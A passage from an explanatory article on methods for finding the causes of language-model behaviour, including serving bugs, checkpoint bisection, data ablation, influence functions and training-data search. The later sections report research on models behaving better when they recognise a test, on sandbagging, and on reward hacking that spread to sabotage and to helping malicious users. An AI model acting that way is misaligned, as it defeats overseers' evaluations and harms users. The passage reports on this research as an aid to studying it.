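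- From 5 August, the system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers, it reached 16 per cent in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in a reply to an English question.
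- In late August, new code exposed an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The most probable next token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

An investigator who ran the same weights on working software would have found nothing wrong. The useful evidence was the code, the settings and the dates of each change. For the compiler error, engineers wrote a short program that failed on the affected chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. That makes it almost certain that the error existed, but does not show everything it affected. Anthropic confirmed that the error had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

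Anthropic took weeks to find the faults even with full access to its own systems. Its tests missed them, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The routing fault could give one customer poor replies repeatedly while another noticed nothing, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

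Outsiders could have learned a lot without Anthropic's records. Amazon and Google also offer Claude through their cloud services, and the second and third faults did not occur there. A tester who found stray Thai characters in replies from Anthropic's API, but not from the same model on the other two services, would have had good reason to suspect the serving software rather than the training.

### Comparing saved versions

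When a behaviour comes from training, saved versions of the model can show when it appeared. If a provider has 1,000 versions in order, and the behaviour appears once and then stays, the provider can test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. About ten tests will find the first version with the behaviour. The provider then knows which data and rewards the model received just before that point, although these may still include thousands of possible causes.

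A similar comparison can show which stage of training matters. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received supervised fine-tuning after pre-training, but no reinforcement learning. The results were very similar on tests of harmful requests, moral dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks.

The researchers had not expected this. They concluded that pre-training and fine-tuning together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributes. They also cautioned against applying the result to other companies' models. OpenAI, for example, traced the goblins in its models' output to reinforcement learning.

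### Retraining without the suspected data

The most direct test of whether some data caused a behaviour is to train the model again without that data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on the full data and another without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. For reflexive pronouns, they checked whether each model gave "The boy hurt himself" a higher probability than "The boy hurt herself". If only the model trained on the full data did, it must have learned the pattern from the removed sentences.

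If both models pass, the result is harder to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a training set. Their models still learned the construction because the data contained related constructions. Removing the obvious examples can therefore leave a behaviour intact even if those examples would have contributed to it.

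Testing every document separately would take one training run per document. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a more efficient method called datamodels, which trains many models on random parts of the data and then fits a formula to the results:

predicted output = b + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the training data included example i and 0 if it did not, b is a constant, and aᵢ is the estimated influence of example i. The method still requires a large number of training runs. Because the formula adds up separate effects, it cannot represent an effect that occurs only when two examples are both included, like the combined effect of changes that OpenAI suspected in GPT-4o.

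### Influence estimates

Influence functions try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. For a training example z and a test example z′, the standard formula is

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example, and ∇L is its gradient. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training error changes with the weights. Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates how much the error on z′ would increase if the developer removed z and retrained.

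The model in the earlier example of forged training data has a single weight w and an error of (w − x)²/2 on an example x. If it trains on 2, 4 and 9 until the average error is as low as possible, w settles at their average, 5. H is 1. On a test value of 8, the error is 4.5 and the gradient is 5 − 8 = −3.

| Example removed | Its gradient | Estimated change in the test error | Actual change after retraining |
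|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −3 | −3.4 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 9 | −4 | +4 | +8 |

The estimates rank the examples correctly, but the estimate for 9 is half the true effect because the formula describes a very small reduction in an example's importance. Removing one of three examples is a large reduction.

This error shrinks as the training set grows, but the formula has other problems when applied to large language models. H has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, which rarely happens with large networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting data.

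Sindlinger and colleagues checked three approximations against data they had deliberately left out. The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but some did not contain the pattern or fact in question. A high score may come from another feature that the two texts share.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested influence estimates on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found that document about 90 per cent of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent of them. The success rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70 to 45 per cent. This is a serious weakness because real training data often repeats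 a fact many times.

Part of the problem was how the methods measured error. The standard measure multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, this factor shrinks the gradients of the tokens that state it to a hundredth of their size. Yu and colleagues switched to a measure without the factor and scored each document only by its most influential tokens. These changes added 35 to 72 percentage points to the share of correct documents found.

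Influence estimates are most useful for choosing which data to remove in a retraining test. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports such a test on small models. Removing the 20 to 100 examples that its method ranked highest and retraining from scratch made the test texts harder to predict than removing the examples that other methods ranked highest. The test used only four texts, and the paper describes retraining from scratch as intractable in most practical settings.

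### Why a matching text may not be the cause

With a fully open model, anyone can search the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's reply and the model's entire training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest version. A search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply. The tool uses an index that sorts every position in the data by the text that follows it, much like a dictionary. Each lookup step can rule out half of the remaining entries, so doubling the data adds only about one step.

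In one example, OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that contained the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model needed that document to write it, since it could have learned the phrase from other texts or put the words together itself. OLMoTrace's developers say that users should not interpret the documents it finds as causes of the output.

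To show that the fan fiction was a cause, someone would have to retrain the model without it, repeat the prompt many times and find that the phrase appeared less often. If other documents also contained the phrase, removing only one of them might make no measurable difference, even though the whole group could still be the cause.

A search can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupted the exact match, and OLMoTrace did much worse than another method on passages longer than 15 tokens.

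Some causes of a model's behavior, such as rewards, can't be found by searching its training text. A search for "goblin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data would have found many examples, but not the reward that OpenAI thinks made earlier models write them.

### Whether a model recognises a test

Weights are more useful for studying what a model does now than for finding where a habit came from. They may help determine whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, which the UK AI Security Institute could not rule out for Anthropic's newer models. A model's written reasoning cannot settle this, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

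A researcher with the weights can record the model's activations on obvious tests and on ordinary requests, then calculate the average difference between the two sets. Subtracting this difference from the activations during another test should weaken whatever the model uses to tell tests from ordinary requests. If the model then behaves worse, it may have behaved better before because it recognized the test.

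Suppose a model cheats in 2 of 100 normal runs and in 20 of 100 runs after the change. The researcher must also try random changes of the same size, because any disturbance might make the model less reliable. If the random changes produce cheating in 3 of 100 runs, the result is good evidence that the model had recognised the test and cheated less because of it. If they produce cheating in 18, the result is very weak evidence of this.

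Activation measurements can also respond to something other than what they are meant to detect. In the sandbagging experiment, the deception measurement reacted to double negatives. A measurement of test recognition might similarly respond to the formal wording of test questions, so researchers need to check it on tests that look like ordinary requests.

### The cost of testing a cause

Someone with only GPT-5.5's weights could have measured how often it mentioned goblins and perhaps found the activations involved. They would have had little reason to suspect the Nerdy personality, because OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with it. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack also did not determine how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

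A provider has the training records but can seldom afford to retrain a leading model from the start to test each suspected cause. One extra run may not be enough, because training involves random choices and two runs on the same data can give different results. Repeating only the suspected stage costs less. This would have been possible with GPT-4o, where the changes were made after pre-training, but a habit that comes from the pre-training data is much more expensive to test.

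Researchers can also test a suspected cause on cheaper models, though the result may not carry over. Anthropic trained a model on its real coding tasks and found that after learning to cheat on them, the model also sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, these models consistently learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct appeared only in some models and some runs. Anthropic's finding may still be correct for its own model, which outsiders cannot retrain.
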